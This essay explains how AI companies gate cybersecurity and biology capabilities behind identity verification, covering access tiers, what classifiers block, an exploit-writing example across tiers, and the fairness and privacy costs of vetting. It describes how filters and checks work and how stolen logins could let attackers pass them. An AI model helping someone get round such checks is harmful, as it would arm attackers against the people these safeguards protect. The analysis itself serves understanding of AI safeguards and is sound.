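An identity check can separate honest users from attackers better than anything they type, and AI companies have begun using such checks to decide which filters each user gets. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities.

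Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity use show where a user's identity matters. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all *prohibited* uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, and to allow *benign* uses, such as debugging or analysing malware. *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. *High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to test its security. An authorised test and a real attack can look identical, so Anthropic decided to block such requests until it could limit access to people it had reason to trust.

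According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos is less restricted and available only to vetted users. On a test of how well AI agents do scientific work, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap would be much larger for someone who works only on the restricted subjects.

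Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, as of October 2026:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
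| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The categories for Fable 5 also prohibit some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software. Professional red teams, which imitate attackers, would presumably need these techniques. Many limits that are absolute for an ordinary user are therefore conditional for the company, and far fewer are absolute for both.

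*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates OpenAI's access levels with a published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asks for a program that exploits the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and may offer a scanner instead. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but declines to run it against a live website. Given that last request, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has stricter access requirements, prepares the attack and tries it on a local test system. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so the levels differ mostly in their limits rather than in the model's skill.

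The example also shows that checking who a user is does not establish that they have permission to attack that website. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about targets and authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a newer model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should help when an agent strays from its task, but not when a dishonest user sets a false scope.

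Vetting also depends on account security. In the earlier calculation, an identity check that 0.6% of attackers could pass lowered the odds of harm to 1 in 100,000. If stolen logins raised that share to 6%, the odds would be 1 in 10,000, which is the filter's threshold. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to use phishing-resistant logins, replace access keys at least every seven days and run background checks.

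At Anthropic, approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology filters unchanged, so biologists need a separate approval. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos and other models with more permissive safeguards for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In its description of the program, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

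### Is vetted access fair?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an early restricted model. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and that selective access lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. A security firm that either company turns down may lose customers to a rival with access.

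Small projects may be at greater risk. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, but the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on can't afford them. Attackers will eventually get equivalent models, and the volunteers may not have fixed their software by then.

The objection is strongest against the narrowest programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individual open-source maintainers with an ordinary paid subscription. But independent penetration testers cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for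 at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and the operator of a foreign power grid might reasonably be uncomfortable with that.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes clear criteria and automated identity checks instead. Published criteria make favouritism harder, although OpenAI still writes them. Anthropic also publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it keeps the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. An appeal to someone outside the company would address concerns about favouritism better than a second application to the company.

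Unequal access is still better than the same strict limit for everyone if it lets many defenders work without helping many attackers. Giving a hospital access doesn't make a maintainer without it less protected, and the maintainer may benefit if the hospital's security team reports a flaw in the maintainer's code. O'Shei's point about volunteers is a good reason to widen access and pay for their security work, but a weak reason to remove the limit for everyone.

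### Privacy

Users give up some personal information in exchange for access. Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires everyone in its cybersecurity programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption, and by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may not be available to customers who want it to store none of their data.

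Keeping records is useful because a person can pass the identity check and misuse the model later, and because an attack may become recognisable only over many requests that each look like ordinary testing. Without records, the provider would rely entirely on a judgement it made before the work began. But the records may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, so anyone who broke into the provider's systems could find a list of ways to attack its customers.

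Fairness and privacy also conflict here. A large company can use certificates and annual reports to show that it is legitimate, while an independent researcher has little to offer except identity documents. Opening the programmes to more individuals therefore means collecting more personal data, unless a trusted outside body checks the documents and tells the provider only whether the applicant passed.

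Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. This would reduce the risk of keeping many customers' secrets in one place, but it is meant for organisations and would not help an individual researcher. Until it is generally available, a penetration tester whose contract with a bank forbids sharing data may be unable to use the model, even after passing every identity check.
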